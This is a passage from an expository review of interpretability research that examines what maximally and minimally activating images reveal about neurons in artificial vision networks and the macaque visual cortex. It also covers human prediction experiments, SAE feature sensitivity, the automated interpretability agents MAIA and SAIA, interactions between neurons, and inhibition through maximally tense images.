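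Oikarinen and Weng tested whether low activations matter to the network by ablating the neurons in ResNet-50 one at a time and measuring the effect on every image in the validation set. They measured impact as the average of the change in accuracy and the change in loss. Loss is lower when the network gives more probability to the correct class. For each neuron, they ranked the images by activation and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top-ranked images.

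| Images included, highest activations first | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Across all layers, each of the top 15 images has nearly nine times the impact of an average image, but they are so few that together they account for about 0.25% of the total impact. The top images are less unrepresentative in the last block, where impact is more concentrated at the top, than in the first layer, where it is spread almost evenly.

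These figures probably overstate the importance of low activations. The calculation adds up the sizes of all changes, whether they help or harm the network's predictions, so tens of thousands of tiny changes can outweigh a few large ones. Zero is also an abnormal value for a neuron that is moderately active on most images, so setting it to zero disturbs later layers even where the neuron's exact level would not have mattered.

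### Images that suppress a neuron

Many biological neurons fire at a steady rate when an animal sees only a grey screen, so an image can lower their activity as well as raise it. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of image.

The researchers recorded 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, an intermediate area, using two macaques for each area. The monkeys looked at a fixation spot while at least 7,500 different photographs per session appeared for 120 milliseconds each. Because these photographs covered very little of the range of possible images, the researchers used the recordings to train digital twins, which are models that predict each neuron's responses. Each twin combined an image-processing network shared by many neurons with a small component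 fitted to one neuron. The researchers kept a neuron only if its twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses to photographs left out of training. This retained 443 of the V1 neurons (98%) but only 205 of the V4 neurons (52%).

The researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through each twin, sorted the predicted responses and computed their skewness. With a standing for the response to one image, the standard definition is

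skewness = average of ((a − mean) / standard deviation)³

A symmetrical response profile has a skewness of 0. A neuron that stays near its resting rate for most images and fires strongly for a few has a large positive skewness. The neurons x, x²⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)²⁰ have the same top nine inputs but skewnesses of 0, 4.0 and −4.0.

The recorded neurons formed a continuum from sparse to non-sparse. For convenience, Karantzas and colleagues called a neuron sparse if the skewness of its responses was above 2. By this standard, 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%) were non-sparse. Neurons with higher resting rates tended to be less sparse, as one would expect if their responses vary in both directions around that rate.

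For each non-sparse neuron, the researchers collected the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses and synthesised images for both extremes. All images had the same overall contrast within the neuron's receptive field. The least activating images were as coherent as the most activating ones. In V1 they showed edges and textures that differed from the preferred ones in orientation or spacing, and in V4 they showed other contours, colours or textures. If the neurons were plain feature detectors, their least activating images should have been unrelated to one another, since almost anything fails to excite a detector. The researchers checked this coherence with DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of image similarity. For all 168 V4 neurons and 281 of the 315 V1 neurons, the ten least activating images resembled one another significantly more than they resembled random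 images.

A neuron's most activating images also differed from one another. For many V1 neurons, the images shared an edge orientation but not an edge position, and for several V4 neurons, they shared a texture but not a colour. To reveal this kind of tolerance, neuroscientists use diverse exciting inputs, which are sets of images that all excite a neuron strongly but differ as much as possible. A single best image would suggest that the position or colour mattered.

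To test whether the least activating images are simply the reverse of the preferred ones, Karantzas and colleagues simulated the two textbook types of V1 cell, both built from the same filter, a small patch of stripes. The simulated simple cell multiplies the filter by the image, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. Its response is lowest for stripes of the same orientation with light and dark exchanged. The simulated complex cell squares the outputs of several filters with shifted stripes and adds the squares. Its lowest possible response is zero, which many unrelated images produce, so its least activating images have nothing in common. The recorded neurons matched neither simulation, because their least activating images were coherent but differed from the preferred ones in more than the position of the stripes.

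V4 neurons' responses changed gradually between their least and most activating images. Karantzas and colleagues measured how similar about 200,000 computer-rendered images were to each neuron's most and least activating images, then predicted its response as a linear function of the two similarities. For non-sparse neurons, this explained 23% of the variance on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced both reference images. Replacing only the least activating image made the predictions worse for non-sparse neurons but hardly affected them for sparse ones. The most and least activating images therefore help predict responses to other images. However, the paper's description of V4 responses as well approximated in this way is generous, because 77% of the variance in non-sparse neurons remains unexplained.

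The features that excite one neuron often suppress another in the same area. In recordings from two monkeys, a neuron's most and least activating images tended to produce unusually strong or weak responses in other neurons, including those of the other monkey, whereas random images produced every level of response about equally often. Recordings from three visual areas in eight mice showed the same general pattern.

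Most of these results concern the twins' predictions, not recorded responses. The recordings allowed a limited check, with 75 test photographs for V1 and 150 for V4. Non-sparse neurons did tend to fire below their resting rate for the photograph with the lowest predicted response. The prediction was nearly useless for sparse neurons, because their responses to most images hardly differ. These neurons still fit the older view of a cell that signals one feature and is otherwise quiet. Separately trained models agreed on which images were extreme, but they were trained on recordings of the same neurons.

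A referee questioned the V4 results because the twins had predicted about half the neurons poorly. Karantzas and colleagues replied that they had analysed only the well-predicted neurons. This answers the objection for those neurons, but the others may behave differently. The referee also objected that equal overall contrast is a fair control only if neurons respond linearly. Karantzas and colleagues accepted this and now write that effects of contrast "cannot be entirely excluded", especially for suppression. The referee also pointed out that other researchers had already found suppression by specific features, and doubted that the term "dual-feature selectivity" was much of a conceptual advance. The work is new mostly in the scale of its search and in finding the same organisation across areas and species.

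### Testing the low end in a living brain

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, tested whether photographs predicted to suppress a neuron do so. They trained network models on recordings from V4 and used them to search 500,000 photographs for the ten predicted to excite each neuron most and the ten predicted to suppress it most. In a later session, they showed the monkey these photographs and hundreds of random ones. For the median neuron, the typical response to the exciting photographs was higher than 98.5% of the responses to random ones, while the typical response to the suppressing photographs was higher than only 5.5% of them.

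The suppressing photographs also lowered firing below its level during a blank grey screen, so the low firing was not just a lack of excitation. However, the blank screen immediately followed each photograph, and a rebound from suppression could explain part of the difference.

Gondur and colleagues call the images that produce a neuron's strongest and weakest responses preferred and anti-preferred. They found that a V4 neuron's preferred features give little information about its anti-preferred ones. Two neurons with similar preferred features will probably have different anti-preferred features, so a researcher can't infer a neuron's anti-preferred images by assuming they are the opposite of its preferred ones. This result comes from models of 219 neurons and could change with a larger sample.

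In the most direct test of what the top images leave out, researchers trained small networks to reproduce the responses of a model V4 neuron from a limited number of images, then tested them on random photographs not used in training. With fewer than about 5,000 training images, an even mix of preferred and anti-preferred photographs worked better than a random selection. Either kind alone worked worse than a random selection. Images synthesised to maximise and minimise the response also did badly, probably because they were too similar to one another and too unlike photographs. With enough training images, random selection worked better than the even mix.

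In another experiment, volunteers saw two photographs at a time and guessed which one would excite a model V4 neuron more, learning the right answer after each guess. Those who had first seen both preferred and anti-preferred photographs did best, while those who had seen only preferred photographs did about as well as those who had seen no examples. The task used model neurons because the responses of real V4 neurons were too noisy for people to predict.

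### What a ReLU leaves out

These findings do not carry over directly to artificial neurons, many of which end in a ReLU and cannot output less than zero. Suppose that a neuron computes

ReLU(0.5 + p − q)

where p and q are the strengths of two features in the image. On a blank image, the neuron outputs 0.5. Feature p raises the output and feature q lowers it, as in a non-sparse V4 neuron, but only until the output reaches zero. After that, more of q makes no difference. If the constant is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the neuron is already silent on a blank image, and q has no visible effect unless p is also present. Every image with too little p ties for last place, so a list of least activating images would be arbitrary and would not reveal q.

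Some artificial neurons, especially in early layers, resemble the one with the positive constant. Gondur and colleagues measured the skewness of neurons' responses in ResNet-50 after the ReLU and compared it with recordings from three areas of the macaque visual cortex.

| Neurons | Median skewness |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 1.17 |
| Macaque V4, their own recordings | 0.87 |
| Macaque V4, public dataset | 0.41 |
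| Macaque IT | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, early layer | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50, middle layer | 2.06 |
| ResNet-50, late layer | 4.43 |

The early layer's response profiles are close to those in V1. Profiles become more one-sided deeper in the network, but not deeper in the monkey's visual system. Researchers mostly want labels for neurons in the network's deeper layers, so they use maximally activating images most often where the images omit the least information about low responses.

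A researcher can read the neuron's sum before the ReLU, where suppression by q appears as a negative number. Later layers do not receive this number, and it seems to contain less useful information than suppression does in V4. Gondur and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise objects from the responses of the model V4 neurons. When they removed the part of each response below a threshold, the classifier needed 2.5 times as many neurons to reach the same accuracy. For the sums in ResNet-50, it needed 1.6 times as many.

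Top images were also more informative for ResNet-50 than for V4. In a repeat of the imitation experiment with 219 ResNet-50 neurons and 2,000 training images, top images alone worked better than a random selection. A random sample contains few of the images that activate a neuron with a strongly skewed profile, so it can be a poor guide to what the neuron detects. Volunteers who guessed the responses of ResNet-50 neurons did about as well after seeing only top images as after seeing both the most and least activating ones.

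Adding the lowest-ranked photographs substantially improved the imitations, even though the neurons hardly responded to those photographs. Gondur and colleagues illustrate the likely reason with a neuron that detects dogs. A network trained only on photographs of dogs may learn how the neuron's response varies with breed, size and fur, but it cannot learn that the neuron ignores cats and aeroplanes.

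## How well maximally activating images predict a neuron's behaviour

Maximally activating images leave out most of a neuron's responses, but people may still learn enough from them to predict the rest. A description such as "snow" implies a prediction about any new image, so researchers can test it on images that weren't used to produce it. The best evidence for the method comes from these tests. People are right more than 90% of the time in some tests but barely beat guessing in others, and much of the difference comes from which images the researchers chose.

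### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first experiment of this kind on neurons in the middle layers of the network Inception-V1. One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a neuron, and the other showed nine that activated it least. Two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range, appeared between them. Participants picked the photograph they thought activated the neuron strongly, a choice that guessing would get right half the time. They then rated their confidence and learned the right answer.

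The ten participants chose correctly on 92% of trials when the reference images were photographs and on 82% when the images were synthesised with the method of Olah and colleagues. Without reference images, they were close to chance. On correct trials, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs than with synthesised images. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

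Participants did only slightly better on neurons that had been published because their visualisations looked clear than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against an old suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy was 73% with a single maximally activating photograph and 64% with a single synthesised image. With nine maximally and nine minimally activating images, it rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesised images.

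Borowski and colleagues defend testing both synthesised and photographic reference images on photographs because people mostly want to understand how networks process ordinary images, which is reasonable. But participants can also do well by relying on coincidences that synthesised images are supposed to remove. If a neuron responds to branches and its top photographs all show birds on branches, a participant who wrongly concludes that it responds to birds will still usually pick the right photograph, because birds and branches also appear together in new photographs.

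The researchers write that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and that they could not tell how they had done it. People may have matched the general look of the images without being able to name what the neuron responds to. Hidden neurons are hard to name, at least in AlexNet. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) synthesised 100 images for each neuron, using a trained image generator to make them realistic. They asked 333 people whether a neuron's images had an object, animal or place in common, and counted the neuron as interpretable if at least 80% of its raters said yes. In the output layer, 59.3% of neurons were interpretable, compared with only 4.3% in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the layer after it.

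In the output layer, the objects that people named almost always matched the class the neuron was trained to recognise. For the few interpretable neurons in the two hidden layers, the named objects matched the class with the strongest activations only 34% and 23% of the time. But the question was narrow. A neuron whose images all show the same green stripes would count as uninterpretable, even though anyone who had seen those images could pick out the stripier of two photographs. The low percentages show that few hidden neurons in AlexNet have images that look like a particular object, but the images could still be useful for prediction.

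### Covering part of an image

A harder task removes some of the help that participants get from coincidences. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch of uniform colour covering part of it. After trying every position for the patch, they placed it where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and tried to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. Someone who thinks that a branch neuron responds to birds will tend to choose wrongly, because covering the bird leaves the branch in view.

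Synthesised images helped participants about as much as photographs did, even though this task should have been ideal for images that supposedly isolate the feature that causes a neuron to activate. Participants who saw synthesised images were right 67% or 68% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 67% for those who saw top photographs or a mixture of the two. Those who saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most were right 66% of the time. Participants without any reference images were still right 60% of the time.

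People can beat chance without knowing anything about the neuron because a patch over the main object usually lowers the activation more than a patch over the background. Always choosing the copy with the main object less covered would have been right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose patch hid the more uniform region. The reference images raised accuracy by seven or eight percentage points, to about four or five points above what either rule would have achieved.

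Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The researchers discarded participants who failed attention checks. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, also did the same trials and scored between 68% and 73% with reference images and 62% without.

Accuracy differed greatly between neurons. Participants did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but for most of the neurons tested they were near chance or a little above it. They also did better when the neuron's activation differed more between the two copies. The square was always the same size, so it could hide several features at once or only part of one, which may explain some of the errors. Even so, the experiment gives little support to the idea that synthesised images show causes of a neuron's activation that photographs don't.

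### Moving away from the extremes

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether newer networks are easier to understand. There was reason to hope so, because larger networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people, and a layer with more neurons has less need to represent several features with the same neuron. The study repeated the two-photograph task on 767 neurons from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants and 30 different people judging each neuron. The networks ranged from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of the roughly one million in ImageNet.

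With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. None was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder. Top photographs were more useful than synthesised images for all nine networks. The researchers found no meaningful relation between how few images a neuron responded to and how well people predicted its behaviour. All nine networks are small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show whether much larger ones would differ.

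An accuracy of 80% across nine networks is good evidence that top images carry information about what activates a neuron, but the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's activations. For two of the networks, the researchers also took test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile, leaving the reference images unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where it was close to chance for synthesised images. Neurons that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict at less extreme activations.

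The neuron may respond to something different at lower activations, but that would be a reason to include moderately activating images when testing a description, even if it makes the test harder. The researchers thought such a difference unlikely, since activations formed a single smooth distribution without a separate peak at the top. However, a smooth distribution doesn't show what the images contain. A neuron can respond to snow at high activations and dogs at moderate ones without any gap between the two, as Oikarinen and Weng found.

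The most demanding test covers a neuron's whole range of responses. Earlier evaluations of written descriptions usually showed raters the top images and asked whether the description fitted. The word "animal" could pass such a test for a neuron that responds only to dogs. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues instead measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Having three people label every photograph for a single description would have cost about $600. The researchers reduced this to 72 cents by having two people label 90 photographs, chosen mostly from those likely to affect the correlation, and correcting for the uneven selection.

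They compared five methods on 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two networks. A one-concept version of Oikarinen and Weng's weighted descriptions had the best average correlation, 0.19. CLIP-Dissect came second with 0.16, and the other three scored about 0.12. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

Part of the shortfall comes from the measurement. Raters gave wrong answers about 13% of the time, and a concept that is either present or absent cannot match every gradation in a neuron's response. When a vision-language model replaced the raters, using a weighted combination of concepts instead of a single one raised the best method's correlation for one of the networks from 0.30 to 0.35. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this method did best because it was the only one of the five fitted to the whole range of activations.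 That is plausible, but CLIP-Dissect came second using only each neuron's top images, so fitting the full range cannot be the only thing that matters.

An accuracy of 80% or 90% and a correlation of 0.19 may look contradictory, but the same description can produce both. Suppose that people judge how well each image fits a description, that their judgements have a correlation r with the neuron's activation, and that both follow bell curves. If two images differ in activation by d standard deviations, the probability of choosing the right one is

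N( r·d / √(2(1 − r²)) )

where N(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With r = 0.19, this gives:

| Images to choose between | Difference in activation, in standard deviations | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest of 50,000 | 8.2 | 87% |
| 99th and 1st percentiles | 4.7 | 74% |
| 95th and 5th percentiles | 3.3 | 67% |
| 85th and 15th percentiles | 2.1 | 61% |
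| Two random images | varies | 56% |

These numbers show how much the choice of test images can matter. The description is equally good in every row, but a researcher could report anything from 56% to 87% for it. The numbers are not estimates for any particular network, because many real neurons have skewed activations.

Even a participant who always chose correctly between two images would not know a neuron's full response profile, because the task tests the order of the neuron's responses and not their size. Someone who always picked the larger input would make no mistakes on the example neurons x, x²⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)²⁰, but still could not tell them apart.

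### Similar inputs that do not activate the neuron

Top images show what is usually present when a neuron is very active. They don't show how often the neuron is active when the same thing is present. These are two different probabilities:

P(concept present | neuron very active) and P(neuron active | concept present)

Nearly all of a neuron's top images can show the same object, even when they are only a small share of the images of that object. In the AlexNet study by Gale and colleagues, 95 of the top 100 photographs for one hidden neuron showed Monarch butterflies. Under a common rule, which requires 75% of the top images to show the same object, the neuron would count as a Monarch detector. But those 95 photographs were less than 8% of the Monarchs that the network had classified correctly. The neuron's activations for the others were spread over the whole range, and its most common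 response to a Monarch was zero.

The researchers conclude that calling the neuron a Monarch detector is misleading. Their most striking fact, that zero is the most common activation for Monarch photographs, is weaker than it sounds, because only 72 of the photographs (5.8%) gave exactly zero. Zero is the most common value because a ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, while positive activations are spread over many values. The neuron responded to about 94% of the Monarchs, though most of these responses were not strong. "Monarch" is a fair guess at what activates the neuron most, but a low activation is poor evidence that an image contains no Monarch.

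Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the second probability for thousands of SAE features in language models. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it, including the ten strongest examples, and had the model write ten similar passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. The test uses no written description of the feature, so a badly worded description can't cause a low score.

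Most features did well. In the largest SAEs, which had about a million features, average sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.87. In one of these SAEs, 1,347 of the features tested scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability. Only 82 of these (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. This is mostly reassuring for anyone who describes features by their top examples, although Tian and colleagues describe it as many interpretable features having poor sensitivity.

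The failures seem to be genuine. Human raters who did not know where each passage came from judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, does not activate because a more specific one, such as one for algebra, activates instead. Someone who reads only the general feature's top examples would not notice these failures.

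Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features. True sensitivity may be lower for both sizes, because the researchers left out rare features and those that needed a longer passage to activate. This removed 79% of the sampled features in the largest SAEs. The experiment covered only text, so it doesn't show how often SAE features in vision networks miss similar images.

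### Descriptions tested by experiment

A person who suspects that a neuron responds to butterflies can test this by removing the butterfly from a photograph or by finding a butterfly in an unusual setting. Automated systems can now run such tests too. MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a language model with tools for examining a neuron. As Oikarinen and colleagues describe it, MAIA can look at maximally activating images, generate new images and edit existing ones. It records how the neuron responds, revises its hypothesis and runs further experiments before it produces a final description.

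In principle, this should correct many errors that come from using top images alone. If the top photographs show cats in cartons, MAIA can generate images of an empty carton and of a cat without one. In the comparison of five methods, however, its descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the neurons' activations, below CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is because methods built on language models tended to produce overly specific descriptions of the highest activations, and the quality of their descriptions varied more from neuron to neuron. The comparison used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better with the same tools.

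Experiments also cost more. Describing 100 neurons with MAIA cost $65 for one network and $116 for the other, including repeat runs for neurons that got no description the first time. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for an SAE with thousands of features but affordable for a classifier that uses only a few selected concepts.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a related system that investigates which visual attributes a classifier relies on and adds a final check of its conclusion. If SAIA concludes, for instance, that a classifier recognises suits more readily in corporate settings, it generates new images with and without that setting and scores its explanation by how well it matches the classifier's responses. The new images can reveal that a conclusion is wrong even if it fit the images that suggested it.

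*Letting the neural code speak* applied a similar check to neurons in the macaque brain. The researchers used digital twins of the neurons to find the 15 photographs that should excite each neuron most and the 15 that should excite it least. A language model captioned the photographs in detail, summarised what each set had in common, and turned each summary into 15 prompts for an image generator. The digital twin then predicted the neuron's response to the generated images. Because language models are bad at specifying exact positions and angles, the researchers also rotated, shifted and rescaled each generated image and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response.

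| Area and type of description | Target, relative to natural images | Neurons that reached it | Same search on random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, exciting | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

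This is probably the strongest evidence that short descriptions drawn from extreme images can capture what a neuron responds to. The suppressing descriptions cover only neurons active enough at rest for suppression to be visible, which is consistent with the dual-feature selectivity found in both areas. They worked much less well in V1, perhaps because the exact angle and spacing of stripes are hard to specify in words.

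The comparison with random photographs probably overstates the method's advantage. A neuron counts as a success if its best generated image reaches the target. With 15 random photographs, the chance that at least one is in a neuron's top 5% is 54%, even without rotating or shifting them. The control figure is only 8.8%, which suggests that the researchers did not take the best of 15 photographs in the same way. The descriptions would still do better in a stricter comparison, because the chance that at least one of 15 random photographs is in the top 1% is about 14% without rotating or shifting, well below 84.4%.

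Digital twins predicted all the responses in this test, and no monkey saw the generated images. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin were trained on overlapping kinds of photograph, so their outputs may match one another better than they match the responses of real neurons. One successful image per neuron shows that a description can lead to an image that excites the neuron, but not that most images fitting the description would. Showing that would require a measure like the one Tian and colleagues used for text.

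### What a correct prediction leaves open

In nearly all of these tests, a participant, a language model or a digital twin predicts a neuron's activation, and the researchers compare the prediction with the activation that the network or the twin produces. Changing a hidden neuron's outgoing weights would therefore leave these scores the same, even if it changed the neuron's effect on the network's output.

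In the occlusion experiment, the researchers also intervened on the image and measured the neuron. Although the title refers to causal understanding, they tested what causes the neuron to activate, not the effects of that activation. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise use correlations to evaluate explanations of how inputs affect a neuron. They write that explanations of how a neuron affects the output will need a different kind of test.

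The distinction matters less in the output layer, where a neuron's activation is part of the network's output. SAIA can therefore provide some information about a classifier's behaviour by measuring how the classifier responds to new images. For a hidden neuron, researchers have to test the effect on the output separately.

How much this limits the use of top images depends on the purpose. Someone using a snow neuron to find snowy photographs in a large collection only needs to know which images activate it. If the search returns only the images with the highest activations, good predictions at the top of the range may be enough. Finding all the snowy photographs also requires the neuron to respond whenever snow is present. Someone who wants to add snow to a generated picture by clamping the neuron needs to know how it affects the output, which even perfect predictions of its activations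 would not show.

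## How neurons combine nonlinearly

A hidden neuron affects the output only through later layers, which add its activation to those of many other neurons and then apply a nonlinear function. What one neuron contributes can therefore depend on what the others are doing. To measure this for two neurons, h₁ and h₂, take the output y of a later unit in four cases:

I = y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0)

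The numbers in brackets are the values of h₁ and h₂, and everything else in the network stays fixed. The interaction, I, is the effect of switching on h₁ while h₂ is on, y(1,1) − y(0,1), minus the effect of switching it on while h₂ is off, y(1,0) − y(0,0). When I is zero, the separate effects of the two neurons add up to their joint effect.

### Two circuits with the same maximally activating images

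The later neuron y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) works like a logical AND because it is active only when both of its inputs are on.

| h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Switching on h₁ adds 1 when h₂ is on and nothing when h₂ is off.

The unit y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁) works like an exclusive or (XOR), because it is active when exactly one of its inputs is on.

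| h₁ | h₂ | ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | ReLU(h₂ − h₁) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Switching on h₁ adds 1 when h₂ is off and subtracts 1 when h₂ is on.

Suppose h₁ responds to snow. Its maximally activating images depend on the weights leading into it, which can be identical in both circuits, so a researcher would see the same snowy photographs and choose the same label. More snow never lowers the output of the AND circuit, but it raises the output of the XOR circuit on some images and lowers it on others. If h₂ is on for half the images whether or not they show snow, the average effect of h₁ in the XOR circuit is zero, and a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that h₁ does nothing.

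The interaction depends on the values chosen for the two neurons. If h₁ and h₂ in the AND circuit never exceed 0.5, the output is always 0 and so is the interaction. The interaction also depends on what comes after the neurons. In many classifiers, each class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so two neurons in that layer don't interact in their effect on the scores, however complicated their own responses are.

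*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four-term formula to language models, replacing h₁ with one component and h₂ with everything that bypasses it. Researchers usually measure a component's importance by disabling it in a working model, but they could also restore it in a model whose other parts are running on a different input. In the AND circuit, switching off h₁ when both neurons are on lowers the output by 1, but switching it on when both are off doesn't change the output. The difference between these two measurements equals the interaction.

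How much this matters varies greatly. For a grammar task in which the two inputs differed by one word, both measurements ranked the model's attention heads (components that move information between words) almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For a task about names in a medium-sized version of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the rest of the network computes an affine function over the states involved. If that function is smooth but curved, the interaction is at most the product of how far the component's activation moves, how far everything else moves, and how sharply the function curves, so small changes tend to produce small interactions.

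### Excitation and inhibition in the same image

In the term ReLU(h₁ − h₂), h₂ is inhibitory and cancels the excitation from h₁. Real visual systems rely on this arrangement. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) gives the example of retinal cells that signal a moving object but not the shift of the whole scene when the eye moves. All motion excites these cells, but inhibition cancels the excitation where the motion is the same across the visual field. The paper points out that pathways that cancel each other are hard to find because their net effect is zero.

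Top images do not show what inhibits a neuron, since a strongly inhibited neuron is not very active. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied what keeps images from activating neurons in InceptionV1. A useful banana detector, for example, needs some way to tell bananas from ducks' bills. Slightly more than half of the weights in the ImageNet-trained networks they examined are negative, yet researchers have studied inhibition much less than excitation.

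The ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so training has no reason to make one image's sum more negative than another's. This limits what we can learn about inhibition from the images that push a neuron's sum furthest below zero. Outside the first layer, people also found these images hard to make sense of. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 participants six images that strongly excited a direction in one of the network's layers. Participants then saw nine new images and chose the one they thought excited the direction most and the one they thought inhibited it most. They learned the right answers after each trial. They did well at finding the exciting image in all three layers tested, but they found the inhibiting image significantly more often in the first layer than in the middle or late layer. In those two later layers, they could not easily work out the inhibiting image from the exciting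 ones.

The first layer is easier because a first-layer neuron, before its ReLU, computes a weighted sum of pixel values. Reversing the light and dark or the colours of its most activating patch, such as changing orange above black to black above orange, therefore gives roughly its least activating one. The most activating patches of later neurons have no such simple opposite. The experiment's result agrees with this reasoning, though it covered only 15 directions per layer, each the centre of a cluster of similar activation patterns rather than a single neuron.

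The argument about wasted negative values applies to ReLU networks. Some language models use smoother functions that pass on part of a negative sum. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found neurons that use this negative range to distinguish grammatical patterns.

Hamblin and colleagues propose to look instead at maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a neuron at the same time. To find them, they calculate how much each neuron in an earlier layer contributes to the target neuron's sum on a particular image. If hⱼ is the earlier neuron's activation and f is the target's sum before its ReLU, the contribution, or attribution, is

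Sⱼ = (∂f/∂hⱼ) · hⱼ

The derivative is the rate at which f changes with hⱼ. E⁺ is the total of the positive attributions, E⁻ is the total size of the negative ones, and E⁺ − E⁻ is approximately f. A neuron with weights of 1 and −1 from two earlier neurons gives the four possible cases. The last column describes the images that Hamblin and colleagues found for each case in neuron 379 of layer mixed3b, which is known as a curve detector.

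| Earlier activations | E⁺ | E⁻ | Sum | Output after ReLU | Images for the curve detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Patches of uniform colour |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Curves in the preferred orientation |
| 0 and 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | Curves in the opposing orientation |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Exciting and inhibiting patterns together |

Three of the four cases give an output of zero, but for different reasons. Removing the negative weight would change the output only for the tense image, from 0 to 3. Tense images therefore show what the negative weight is for, but the most and least activating images do not.

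The curve detector's tense images were of two kinds. In some, a curve in the preferred orientation excited the neuron while a different curve elsewhere in the patch inhibited it. These are easy to understand. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same place in the image through different neurons of the earlier layer, so a heat map highlights the same spot for both and doesn't explain much. For these cases, Hamblin and colleagues synthesised two pictures from each image, one exaggerating the exciting attributions and the other the inhibiting ones. In tests on 20 random neurons in each of five layers, the first kind of picture excited the target neuron and the second inhibited it.

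They also built an attribution atlas, a map of the ways images excite or inhibit one neuron. From 100,000 training images, they kept the 10,000 with the largest attributions and arranged them on a plane so that images with similar attributions lay close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the attributions in each cell and synthesised a picture from each average. The border of each picture shows how strongly the picture activates the neuron.

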